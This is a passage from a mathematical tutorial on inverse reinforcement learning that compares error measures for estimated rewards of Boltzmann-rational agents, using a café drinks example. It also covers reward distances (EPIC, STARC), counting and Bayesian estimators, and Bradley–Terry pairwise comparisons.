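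The KL error suits an observer who wants to imitate the agent, since it compares whole policies. The sup-norm error is the most demanding of the three. An estimate with sup-norm error ε gets every reward gap right to within 2ε, so it remains useful if the café runs out of tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prefer norms because finding the best action may not much help someone who wants a reward that still leads to good behaviour in other settings.

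In the sequential setting, they compare action values instead of rewards. Best-response regret becomes the difference in total true reward over an episode between an optimal policy and one that, at each step, follows the best policy for the current estimate. The KL and sup-norm errors become weighted sums over states. One weight they suggest for state s in round t is √(N(s)/(t − 1)), where N(s) counts earlier visits to s, so a state with one percent of the visits gets a weight of 0.1. They argue this is fair because the observer has little data on states the agent rarely enters.

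Sometimes only a final estimate is needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a bound on cumulative error can be converted into a bound on the error of a final estimate, and vice versa. If the cumulative error is at most f(T), choosing one of the T estimates at random gives an expected error of at most f(T)/T. For the sup-norm error, averaging the estimates achieves the same bound without randomness, because the norm is convex. Best-response regret is not convex, but the observer can pick the action that is best under the most estimates. It is best under at least T/|A| of them, so its regret is at most |A| f(T)/T. Conversely, an observer can rerun a method for final estimates every round. If the method's error after t rounds is at most 1/√t, the cumulative error is at most 2√T.

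The KL error is not a convex function of the estimated rewards either. As tea's estimated lead grows beyond its true value, the error rises from zero and levels off at −log p*(tea) = 0.41, which a convex function cannot do. However, KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so the observer can average the estimated Boltzmann policies instead of the rewards and take (1/β) times the logarithm of the average as the final reward.

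### What the KL error means

The first section derived an identity for the expected reward plus entropy bonus of any policy q. Write J(q) = E_q[R*] + H(q)/β for this total under the true reward. The Boltzmann policy p* maximises J, and rearranging the identity gives

KL(p ‖ p*) = β ( J(p*) − J(p) )

The KL error therefore equals β times the estimated policy's entropy-regularised regret, which is how much lower that policy scores than p* on the objective p* maximises.

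This regret can be positive even when the estimated policy earns more reward than the agent does. The policy for the estimate 4, 2, 0 earns 1.85 a morning under the true reward, while the woman's own policy earns 1.58. But its entropy is 0.44, compared with 0.83 for hers, so its reward plus entropy is lower by 0.12, which is the KL error in the table. Whether that is a real loss depends on why she sometimes orders coffee. If she orders it by mistake, the more extreme policy serves her better, and the KL error penalizes an improvement.

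The opposite order, KL(p* ‖ p), is the expected loss in log-likelihood per observed choice from using p to forecast an agent who follows p*, so it suits the café owner. The two orders can give very different values. When the estimate gives juice a reward of −50, the KL error is only 0.09, because the estimated policy never orders juice and loses little by avoiding it. In the opposite order the divergence is 4.4, because the woman orders juice on 9 percent of mornings and the forecast gives this almost no probability. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for rewards built from known features, the two orders agree up to constant factors once the estimate is close enough to the best-fitting reward.

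The identity extends to soft-optimal agents in the sequential setting. Let π be any policy and π* the soft-optimal policy for the true reward. Let V*(s) and V^π(s) be their expected discounted totals of reward plus entropy bonus, starting from state s. Applying the one-step identity in state s, with Q_soft in place of the reward, gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = (1/β) KL( π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s) ) + γE[ V*(s′) − V^π(s′) ]

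where E averages over the action that π takes and the state that follows. The last term is the same shortfall one step later, so we can substitute the formula into itself repeatedly. The regularised regret of π is then 1/β times the discounted sum of the KL divergences in the states that π visits.

In an episode of fixed length without discounting, that sum equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories, because the transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this version, which in the notation used here is

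KL( trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of π* ) = β × (regularised regret of π)

A small trajectory divergence also limits the loss under rewards not yet specified. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with KL divergence D assign any event probabilities that differ by at most √(D/2). If the total reward of a trajectory always lies in an interval of length B, the two policies' expected total rewards differ by at most B√(D/2).

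The KL error is not a regret for the other kind of Boltzmann agent, which applies softmax to ordinary action values. The trajectory divergence is still a sum of divergences over states, but this agent's policy does not maximise reward plus entropy, so other policies can score higher on that objective. In the earlier example with two doors and β = 1, the agent takes the right door, which leads to more options, 45 percent of the time and scores 2.09. A policy that takes the right door 71 percent of the time scores 2.24. This second policy's KL divergence from the agent's policy is 0.14, but its regret relative to the agent is −0.15.

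The divergence can then be interpreted only state by state. At each state, it equals β times the regularised regret of a single choice, valued as if all later choices were optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their sequential agent with ordinary action values, so their KL error has only this narrower meaning.

### Conversions between the measures

These conversions apply to one round in the stateless setting. They assume that R and R* are normalised the same way and that the sup-norm error is ε. Let a* be the best action under the true reward.

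A small sup-norm error guarantees a small best-response regret. R ranks a_R at least as high as a*, and each reward is off by at most ε, so

R*(a*) ≤ R(a*) + ε ≤ R(a_R) + ε ≤ R*(a_R) + 2ε

The regret is therefore at most 2ε. This is the best possible bound. If two actions have true rewards ε and −ε, an estimate that makes them almost equal but in the wrong order has a regret of 2ε. In the sequential setting, if ε is the largest error in the action values, acting greedily on the estimate can lose up to 2ε at every step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total.

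A small sup-norm error also guarantees a small KL error. Let D = R − R* be the error in each reward, and move from the true reward to the estimate along the line R* + xD, with x going from 0 to 1. Define

g(x) = log Σ_a exp( βR*(a) + βxD(a) )

The first derivative of g is β times the mean of D under the Boltzmann policy at that point of the line, and the second derivative is β² times the variance of D. Since log( p(a)/p*(a) ) = βD(a) − g(1) + g(0), averaging over p gives

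KL(p ‖ p*) = g′(1) − g(1) + g(0) = ∫₀¹ x g″(x) dx

where the last step is integration by parts. D lies between −ε and ε, so its variance is at most ε². The integral of x from 0 to 1 is one half, and hence

KL error ≤ β²ε²/2

For the third estimate in the table, the bound is 0.13, close to the actual KL error of 0.11. Because ε is squared, reducing the sup-norm error tenfold reduces the bound a hundredfold.

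The integral also shows why an error in the reward for juice adds so little to the KL error. When the estimate is close to the truth, the KL error is approximately β²/2 times the variance of D under p*, so an error in an action's reward counts in proportion to how often the agent takes that action.

For this reason there is no general conversion from KL error back to sup-norm error. One exists if no probability is too small. Let κ be the smallest probability that p or p* gives to any action. A step in a proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues bounds the sup-norm error by 2/(βκ) times the largest difference in probability. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives

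ε ≤ √(2 × KL error) / (βκ)

The factor 1/κ is large when the agent almost never takes some action. Averaging the squared errors, weighted by the agent's choice probabilities, gives a smaller factor. For this average, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* obtains 1/√κ for errors in the log-policy, although it uses the KL divergence with its arguments reversed.

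Best-response regret is even less informative about the other errors. If β = 5 in the drinks example and the estimate is almost flat, with tea slightly ahead, the regret is zero but the KL error is about 3.9. The KL error grows without limit as β increases.

In the other direction, an estimate that ranks the wrong action first must have some KL error, and we can calculate the minimum. Suppose R ranks b at least as high as a*, so that p(b) ≥ p(a*). Let q be the policy obtained from p* by replacing the probabilities of a* and b with their geometric mean, √(p*(a*) p*(b)), and then dividing everything by the new total,

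Z = 1 − ( √p*(a*) − √p*(b) )²

Writing out the logarithms gives

KL(p ‖ p*) = KL(p ‖ q) + ½ log( p*(a*)/p*(b) ) × ( p(b) − p(a*) ) − log Z

The first two terms on the right are never negative, so

KL error ≥ −log( 1 − ( √p*(a*) − √p*(b) )² )

An estimate reaches this minimum by moving the rewards of a* and b to their average and leaving the other rewards unchanged. For tea and coffee the minimum is 0.109, so any estimate with a smaller KL error must rank tea first. For tea and juice the minimum is 0.309, the KL error of a flat estimate, because moving their rewards to the average makes all three rewards equal to 1.

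### From cumulative KL error to cumulative regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim in Proposition 4 of their paper that a cumulative KL error of at most f(T) implies a cumulative best-response regret of order f(T), but their proof gives a weaker rate.

The proof begins by replacing the sequence of estimates with a single one whose KL error is at most f(T)/T. By Pinsker's inequality, no action's probability differs between p and p* by more than δ = √(KL/2). With m actions, the top action under R has probability at least 1/m under p. Putting these together, they show that when δ < 1/m the regret per round is at most

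(1/β) log( (1 + mδ)/(1 − mδ) )

For small δ this is about 2mδ/β, which is proportional to the square root of the KL error. Over T rounds the bound is therefore about (m/β)√(2T f(T)). If f(T) is √T, the regret bound is of order T^(3/4), not √T.

The bound on misranking gives the same rate without requiring δ to be small. Suppose that in some round the estimate picks an action b with regret r. Then p*(b) = p*(a*) exp(−βr), and p*(a*) is at least 1/|A|. Since −log(1 − x) ≥ x, the KL error in that round is at least (1 − exp(−βr/2))²/|A|. If the true rewards differ by at most B, this rearranges to

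r ≤ (2/β + B) √( |A| × KL error )

The sum of the square roots of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the numbers' sum, so the cumulative regret is at most (2/β + B)√(|A| T f(T)).

A two-action example shows that the order √(T f(T)) cannot be improved in general. Let the true gap between the actions be Δ, and suppose that in every round the estimate puts them almost level, with the wrong one slightly ahead. The regret is Δ per round. The KL error per round is as close as we like to log cosh(βΔ/2), which for small βΔ is about β²Δ²/8. Choosing Δ = √(8f(T)/T)/β makes the cumulative KL error about f(T), while the cumulative regret is

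TΔ = √(8T f(T)) / β

With β = 1, f(T) = √T and 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.28, the cumulative KL error is about 100 and the cumulative regret is about 2,800. With 100 million rounds, the gap is 0.028, the KL error is about 10,000 and the regret is about 2.8 million. The ratio of regret to KL error grows from 28 to 280, so no constant can relate them.

The gap had to shrink as T grew. If the true reward is fixed and the best action is strictly better than the second-best, cumulative regret is at most of order f(T). In every round where the estimate picks a wrong action b, the KL error is at least the minimum KL error for b. Regret is therefore at most a constant times KL error, where the constant is the largest ratio of regret to minimum KL error among the wrong actions. For the drinks, the ratio is 1/0.109 = 9.2 for coffee and 2/0.309 = 6.5 for juice, so cumulative regret is at most 9.2 times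 cumulative KL error. With two actions and a small gap Δ, the constant is about 8/(β²Δ), which grows without limit as Δ approaches zero.

The correction matters because Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture cumulative KL bounds of order √T for an agent whose behaviour converges to a Boltzmann policy, and expect matching regret bounds to follow from Proposition 4. If the constants may not depend on the gap, those KL bounds instead imply a regret bound of order T^(3/4). Regret of order √T may still be achievable. In the two-action example, an observer watching a Boltzmann agent could tell which action is better after on the order of 1/(β²Δ²) choices, far fewer than T, and would then stop ranking them wrongly. But a proof would have to use something about the estimates besides their KL error.

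### Comparing policies in the same environment

In the sequential setting, a norm of the reward error can be misleading even with unlimited data. The two rewards that fit the two-state agent in the previous step differ by 6 for moving from A, but an observer can use either to rank policies in that environment.

As explained in step one, shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so all rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent's behaviour agree on the difference in value between any two policies. This is Theorem 2 of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. Using (1/β) log π as the reward therefore ranks every policy correctly, including policies unlike anything the agent has done.

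We can check this with the two doors. The left door leads to one option worth 1, and the right door leads to three options worth 0.8 each. The soft-optimal agent goes left with probability 0.289 and right with probability 0.711. With the logarithm of its policy as the reward, going left earns log 0.289 = −1.24, and taking the only option there earns log 1 = 0, for a total of −1.24. Going right earns log 0.711 = −0.34, and taking any one of the three options earns log ⅓ = −1.10, for a total of −1.44. Left is better by 0.20, exactly the true difference, even though the agent usually goes right.

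An observer who doesn't know β can leave out the factor 1/β. This multiplies all value differences by β but changes no ranking. The result holds approximately when the policy is estimated. If the estimate of (1/β) log π is off by at most η everywhere, the best policy under that estimate loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) of true reward. Exact recovery matters only for other purposes, such as interpreting individual rewards or planning in a changed environment.

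The same argument holds for an agent that applies softmax to ordinary action values if we use the reward (1/β) log( π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s) ). Leaving out the maximum would add a state-dependent error, which can change the ranking of policies that visit different states.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Instead of choosing a normalisation, we can use a distance that gives the same answer for all rewards that rank policies alike. Two such distances are common. Both need the true reward, or a trusted stand-in for it, so researchers use them mainly in theory and benchmarks.

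Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It lets the reward depend on the next state and first removes potential shaping by replacing R with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s, for example, the change in the first term cancels against the change in the average over transitions from s. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the scale of the rewards.

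With a single state, the adjustment subtracts the average reward. If the three drinks have equal weight, the estimate 4, 2, 0 is at distance 0 from the truth, and the other three estimates in the table are at distances of about 0.25 or 0.26. So EPIC gives nearly the same distance to the estimate that picks the wrong drink as to two that pick the right one, because it reflects all the reward gaps, including the one between coffee and juice.

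Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from acting optimally for R instead of R* is at most

16 K ‖R*‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R*‖₂ is the size of the true reward and K measures how poorly the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound holds even for transition probabilities that nobody has seen yet, because the distance does not depend on them. It can be very loose. With a uniform distribution, K can be as large as |S|²|A|, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the argument to a related distance, called SRRD, for settings where few transitions are possible or observed.

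A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but a reward estimate can also have low regret when its distance is large. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could be small exactly when regret is low, across all environments. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, and rewards depend only on states, all policies earn the same, so even a very wrong reward estimate causes no regret.

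Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, obtain both properties by fixing the environment. A STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance removes potential shaping and also the S′-redistribution of reward among possible next states. It then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first part is to pick any policy π and compute

c(R)(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′) ]

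where V^π is now the ordinary discounted value of π under R. The result is the reward in the same family whose average under π is zero in every state. With a uniform π, this is the sum-to-zero normalisation from the previous step.

The regret in their theorems applies to any two policies, optimal or not, where the estimate R ranks the second at least as high as the first. It measures how much true reward is lost by switching from the first to the second. Skalse and colleagues express the largest such loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst achievable totals of true reward. They prove that every STARC distance bounds this share from above and below, up to constant factors. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC distances up to constant factors.

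EPIC lacks an upper bound in this form. Its bound scales with ‖R*‖₂, which can be huge even when the achievable totals hardly differ, for instance because the large rewards are on transitions that cannot happen. STARC is better when the environment is known, because it measures the error there more tightly. EPIC offers some protection when the reward will be used in an unknown environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Using absolute instead of squared differences raised the STARC figure to 0.873. They also estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimates ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but gave a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct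 value is zero. They attribute this to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. In large environments, such estimated distances are therefore better for ranking reward estimates than for judging whether any one of them is accurate.

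## Step three: estimate rewards from repeated one-step choices

The easiest agent to learn from has a fixed policy, faces the same actions every time, and has a β that the observer knows. We can rescale the drinks example so that the rewards for tea, coffee and juice are 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 2, which leaves the choice probabilities at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Over another hundred mornings, the woman orders tea 68 times, coffee 22 and juice 10.

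### The counting estimator

Let N(a) be the number of times the agent picks action a in n choices, and let p̂(a) = N(a)/n be its observed frequency. The observer takes these frequencies as the estimated Boltzmann policy and solves for the rewards:

R(a) = (1/β) ( log p̂(a) − (1/|A|) Σ_b log p̂(b) )

Subtracting the average makes the rewards sum to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this estimator, which they call the "averaging strategy", but also allow the rewards to have any other fixed sum.

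For the new record, the estimated gap between tea and coffee is ½ log(68/22) = 0.56, and the estimated gap between coffee and juice is ½ log(22/10) = 0.39. Both true gaps are 0.5. After normalisation, the estimates for tea, coffee and juice are 0.51, −0.06 and −0.45, and the true values are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the sup-norm error is 0.06. The KL error is 0.002. Tea has the highest reward in both, so the best-response regret is zero.

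Counting is also maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood of the record under a policy p is, up to a term that doesn't involve p,

Σ_a N(a) log p(a) = −nH(p̂) − n KL(p̂ ‖ p)

Only the KL term depends on p, and it is zero when p = p̂. If p̂ has no zeros, it is the Boltzmann policy of some reward function, and no other reward can make the record more likely than that one does. The same identity appears in *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020). It implies that n times the KL error is the logarithm of the record's probability under the estimate divided by its probability under the true reward. Here that is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, so the record is only about 1.2 times as likely under the estimate.

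### The KL error falls as 1/n for every β

KL divergence is the average of a logarithm, which is at most the logarithm of the average. Applied to p̂ and the true policy p*, this gives

KL(p̂ ‖ p*) ≤ log(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ_a ( p̂(a) − p*(a) )² / p*(a)

The frequency of action a has variance p*(a)(1 − p*(a))/n. Dividing by p*(a) and summing over actions gives an expected χ² of (|A| − 1)/n, and hence

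expected KL error ≤ log( 1 + (|A| − 1)/n ) ≤ (|A| − 1)/n

Agrawal (2022), in *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean*, traces this bound to work from 2003. The bound holds for every true policy, and therefore for every finite β. A rare action's frequency fluctuates less, but the χ² formula weights its error more heavily, and the two effects cancel.

When n is large, the bound is at most about twice the average error. This is because 2n times the KL error then follows a chi-square distribution with |A| − 1 degrees of freedom, so the average error is close to (|A| − 1)/(2n). *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) reports a lower bound slightly above this value for a uniform policy with n ≥ 15|A|. For the drinks, the bound after 100 mornings is 0.02 and the average error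 is about 0.01. The error of 0.002 was lucky, since only about 18 percent of such records give an error that small.

The error in a single record is rarely far above its mean. Agrawal proves that it exceeds the mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−min( n²ε²/(24|A|), nε/8 )). Mardia and colleagues find that the standard deviation is of order √|A|/n, while the mean for a uniform policy is of order |A|/n. The spread is therefore small relative to the mean when there are many actions.

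If an observer recomputes the estimate every morning, the expected KL error after n mornings of data is at most (|A| − 1)/n. The expected cumulative KL error over T rounds, excluding the first guess, which is made without data, is at most (|A| − 1)(1 + log T). For three drinks and 10,000 mornings, this bound is about 20.

### The best action emerges exponentially fast

Best-response regret is zero as soon as the most frequent action is the best one. To bound the chance that a worse action b has caught up with the best action a*, score each choice of b as +1, each choice of a* as −1 and everything else as 0. For any x ≥ 1, the probability that the total is zero or more is at most the expected value of x raised to that total, which is

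( p*(b)x + p*(a*)/x + 1 − p*(a*) − p*(b) )^n

The best choice is x = √(p*(a*)/p*(b)), and it gives

P( N(b) ≥ N(a*) ) ≤ ( 1 − (√p*(a*) − √p*(b))² )^n

Since 1 − y ≤ exp(−y), the probability of picking the wrong action is at most the sum of exp(−n(√p*(a*) − √p*(b))²) over all worse actions b. For the drinks, this bound is 13 percent after 20 mornings, 0.6 percent after 50, and about one in 30,000 after 100.

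In step two, the smallest KL error of an estimate that ranks b first was minus the logarithm of the quantity in the large brackets. So the chance of misranking b falls as exp(−n × that smallest error). This is an instance of Sanov's theorem, by which the probability of observing frequencies q falls roughly as exp(−n KL(q ‖ p*)).

The probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum over all future rounds is finite. Multiplying each by the reward lost gives an expected cumulative regret of at most

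Σ_b ( R*(a*) − R*(b) ) / ( √p*(a*) − √p*(b) )²

which is 8.6 for the drinks, however many mornings the observer goes on guessing.

That constant is about 8/(β²Δ) for two actions with a small gap Δ, so it is large when the actions are nearly equally good. But regret over T rounds cannot exceed TΔ, and the smaller of these two limits is greatest when Δ is about √(8/T)/β. The worst-case regret is therefore of order √T/β, which is better than the T^(3/4) that follows from a cumulative KL bound of order √T alone. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a similar count, in which distinguishing a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) comparisons.

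### The rarest action limits the sup-norm error

An estimate of every reward gap must include the gaps to actions the agent hardly ever takes. When n is large enough for both actions to appear many times, the estimated gap between a and b has variance of about

( 1/p*(a) + 1/p*(b) ) / (β²n)

With 100 mornings and β = 2, the standard error is 0.12 for the gap between tea and coffee and 0.18 for the gap between tea and juice.

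If β were 10 and the rewards stayed the same, the woman would order juice about once in 22,000 mornings, and an observer would need about 66,000 mornings for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the tea–juice gap with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 7,900 choices at β = 2 and about 550,000 at β = 10, although the KL bound is the same in both cases.

A Chernoff bound turns the variance calculation into a guarantee. Let p_min be the smallest true probability, δ the permitted chance of failure, and L = log(2|A|/δ). If n p_min ≥ 12L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

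sup-norm error ≤ (3/β) √( 3L / (n p_min) )

In the drinks example with δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 640 mornings at β = 2 and 1.3 million at β = 10. The leading term, summed over T rounds, grows as √(T/p_min)/β, up to logarithmic factors.

For a fixed agent, this is sharper than the sup-norm bound of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which contains the factor 1/κ from step two, and 1/κ is at least 1/p_min. Their proof allows an error of about 1/√n in every frequency, however rare the action, but the frequency of a rare action deviates by only about √(p*(a)/n). At β = 10, 1/p_min is about 150 times as large as 1/√p_min. Their proof also covers agents whose choice probabilities drift (see step five).

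Even the sharper bound grows exponentially with β, since p_min is roughly exp(−β × the range of rewards). No estimator can avoid this growth entirely. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that in the closely related problem of learning from pairs, the worst-case error is infinite unless the observer can assume a limit on the size of the rewards.

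### How much noise is most informative

Too little noise hides the reward gaps, and so does too much, because an agent that chooses almost at random would behave much the same under any rewards. With two actions and a gap of Δ, the product of the two probabilities is 1/(4cosh²(βΔ/2)), and the variance formula becomes

variance of the estimated gap ≈ 4cosh²(βΔ/2) / (β²n)

Holding Δ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives (βΔ/2) tanh(βΔ/2) = 1. The solution is βΔ = 2.4, where the agent takes the better action 92 percent of the time. The table shows how many choices the observer needs for a standard error of 0.05 when Δ = 1.

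| β | Share of choices that go to the better action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 40,400 |
| 1 | 73% | 2,030 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 910 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2,410 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,100 |

The optimum concerns agents, so an observer choosing questions for a given agent should reason differently. Xing shows that a single choice carries Fisher information of β²q(1 − q) about the reward gap, where q is the probability of choosing the first action. Fisher information is the reciprocal of the best achievable variance per observation in large samples. For a fixed β, it peaks at q = ½, so an observer can measure a gap most precisely, in absolute terms, when the agent finds the two actions almost equally good.

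The best amount of noise also depends on the error measure. Noise only makes it harder to identify the best action, because a perfect optimiser picks that action on the first choice if there are no ties. The bound on the KL error is the same at every β. Only an observer who wants to estimate the sizes of the reward gaps needs an agent that makes some mistakes, but not too many.

In an extreme example from *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) construct one-state problems with two actions and an arbitrarily large number of candidate rewards, in which the Boltzmann policy identifies the reward exactly and the optimal policy reveals nothing about it. This happens when the same action is better under every candidate, but by an amount that differs between candidates. They also simulated agents in 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. After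 30 observed steps, an ideal Bayesian observer who knew the agent's type learned more from a Boltzmann agent with β = 10 than from an optimal one. That value of β is specific to the rewards in those environments.

### Actions the agent never chooses

If N(a) is zero, the estimator takes the logarithm of zero and returns a reward of minus infinity. About 15 percent of 20-morning records at β = 2 contain no juice. In a record with 15 teas and 5 coffees, for example, the estimator gives juice a reward of minus infinity.

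The KL error, KL(p̂ ‖ p*), stays finite when an action has an estimated probability of zero, because it averages over the estimated policy and that action contributes nothing. Here the error is 0.095. An observer who needs finite rewards can get arbitrarily close to this value by giving juice a sufficiently negative reward. In the opposite order, KL(p* ‖ p̂) is infinite, because the woman has a positive probability of ordering juice and the estimate gives it zero. Mourtada (2025) explains in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* that plain counts therefore cannot guarantee any finite error in that order across all true policies. van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) show in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* that counts still achieve the |A|/n rate, with probability 1 − δ, if every action has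 a probability of at least 32 log(|A|/δ)/n. For the drinks at β = 2 and δ = 0.05, meeting this condition takes roughly 1,500 mornings.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a constant to every count before taking frequencies. Laplace added 1, and Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed adding ½. With Laplace's rule, the expected value of KL(p* ‖ p̂) is at most (|A| − 1)/(n + 1) for every true policy p*. Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee an expected value below about half that bound for every true policy.

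But smoothing can increase the KL error as this report computes it, with the estimated policy as the first argument. At β = 10, a plausible record of 100 mornings is 99 teas, one coffee and no juice. Plain counts give a KL error of 0.0008. Adding one to each count raises the error to 0.051, because the estimated policy then orders juice on 1 percent of mornings, while the woman orders it on 0.005 percent. Smoothing is the better choice for forecasting her orders, but it may be worse for building an agent that acts as she does.

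Smoothing also doesn't supply the missing information about juice. In the record with 15 teas and 5 coffees, adding 1 to each count puts juice 1.39 below tea, and adding ½ puts it 1.72 below, while the true gap is 1. The data do support a lower bound on the gap. If juice had a probability above 0.14, 20 mornings in a row without it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. If we treat tea's observed frequency as its probability, a juice probability of at most 0.14 puts juice at least about 0.84 below tea.

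A known limit on the rewards helps in much the same way. If the observer is sure that no two drinks differ by more than 1.5, maximum likelihood puts juice 1.5 below tea, because the likelihood keeps rising as juice's reward falls toward that limit. The estimate is finite, but the gap of 1.5 between juice and tea is just the assumed limit.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, makes such assumptions explicit. The observer starts with a prior distribution over rewards and multiplies it by the Boltzmann likelihood:

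posterior probability of R ∝ prior(R) × Π_a π_R(a)^N(a)

where π_R is the Boltzmann policy for R. With a finite list of candidate rewards, as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, the observer can compute this exactly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outside a few special cases the posterior has no closed form and needs approximation. Finding its peak is still easy in the stateless setting if the prior is normal, because the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards. For the record without juice, independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 for each drink put juice 1.71 below tea at the peak. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the gap is 1.20.

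Mourtada points out that Laplace's rule gives the posterior mean policy under a uniform prior over all policies. This prior implies that β times the difference in reward between any two actions follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8. At β = 2, the standard deviation of the difference itself is 0.9, which suits the drinks example. At β = 10 it is only 0.18, and a difference as large as the one between tea and juice has a prior probability of about one in 11,000, which is why smoothing did so badly at that β. An observer who has beliefs about the rewards should put the prior directly on the rewards, so that it doesn't change with β.

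### Sharing information between actions

If a shop sells 1,000 drinks, most counts will be small and many will be zero. The observer can instead describe each drink by a few known features, such as sweetness, caffeine and price, and assume its reward is a weighted sum of them, R(a) = w·φ(a). The log-likelihood remains concave in the weights w. At its maximum, the average features of the drinks chosen equal the average features under the estimated policy. Ziebart's maximum entropy method starts from this matching condition.

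With d features, the large-sample KL error is about d/(2n) instead of (|A| − 1)/(2n). For 1,000 drinks, 5 features and 10,000 choices, that is 0.00025 instead of 0.05. The observer can also estimate rewards for drinks nobody has ordered, provided the features vary enough among the drinks people do order. The reduction in error depends on using the right features. If customers also care about the colour of the cup and the features omit it, the estimates converge to the best-fitting weighted sum of the included features, and some error remains however many choices the observer sees.

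### Pairwise comparisons

Offering the agent only two actions at a time gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b))) )

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its relation to the multinomial logit, in which the agent picks from a longer menu. Bradley–Terry is also the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two outputs of an AI system and a neural network learns a reward that applies to outputs nobody has compared. When people compare whole trajectories, they compare total rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that knowing every choice probability then determines the total for each possible trajectory up to one additive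 constant, but not always the reward at each step.

For a single pair, the estimated reward gap is (1/β) log(wins/losses). With several pairs, these estimates will usually be slightly inconsistent, and maximum likelihood finds the rewards that best fit all the results. With shared features, this is a logistic regression on the difference between the options' features, as *Reviving The Classics* (2025) observes. That paper uses the Fisher information to choose which comparisons to request, favouring pairs that differ in varied ways and have uncertain outcomes.

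An observer who can choose the menu can make rare actions less of a problem. At β = 10, the woman hardly ever orders juice when tea is available, but when offered only coffee and juice, she picks juice about once in 150 choices. If the observer splits n choices equally between two menus, tea or coffee and coffee or juice, and adds the two estimated reward gaps, the estimated gap between tea and juice has a variance of 6/n. With the full menu, the variance is 222/n, so the observer needs 37 times as many choices for the same precision. This assumes that neither her rewards nor β change with the menu.

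Long chains of comparisons are a bad idea when the options are close in value, because the errors accumulate. For 100 almost equally good options, comparing each only with the next gives the estimated gap between the first and last a variance of about 39,000/(β²n). Comparing every option with the same central one gives a variance of about 800/(β²n) for the estimated gap between any two others.

Shah and colleagues determine how the worst-case error depends on the pattern of comparisons. They treat the options as points and the compared pairs as links, which must connect all the options. Their noise parameter σ is 1/β, and they assume that every normalised reward lies between −B and B. Maximum likelihood and the best possible estimator then have the same rates, up to constants that depend on βB:

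- The squared error in the reward gap, averaged over the comparisons made, is of order |A|/(β²n) for any connected pattern.
- The sum of squared errors in the rewards is of order |A|²/(β²n) for the best patterns, which include comparing all pairs equally often and comparing everything with one central option. For a chain it is at least of order |A|³/(β²n).

Letting the agent choose among m options instead of two changes only the constants, as long as m stays bounded. These constants can grow exponentially with βB, for the same reason that the rarest action limited the sup-norm error.

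Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the estimated reward gap for each pair of options separately. The bound has two terms. The first depends on the effective resistance between the two options when each comparison is treated as an electrical resistor. Links in series add resistance and parallel routes reduce it, so the estimated gap can be accurate for two options that were never compared directly if many short routes join them. The second term depends on how well connected the whole network of comparisons is. For some families of networks, the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

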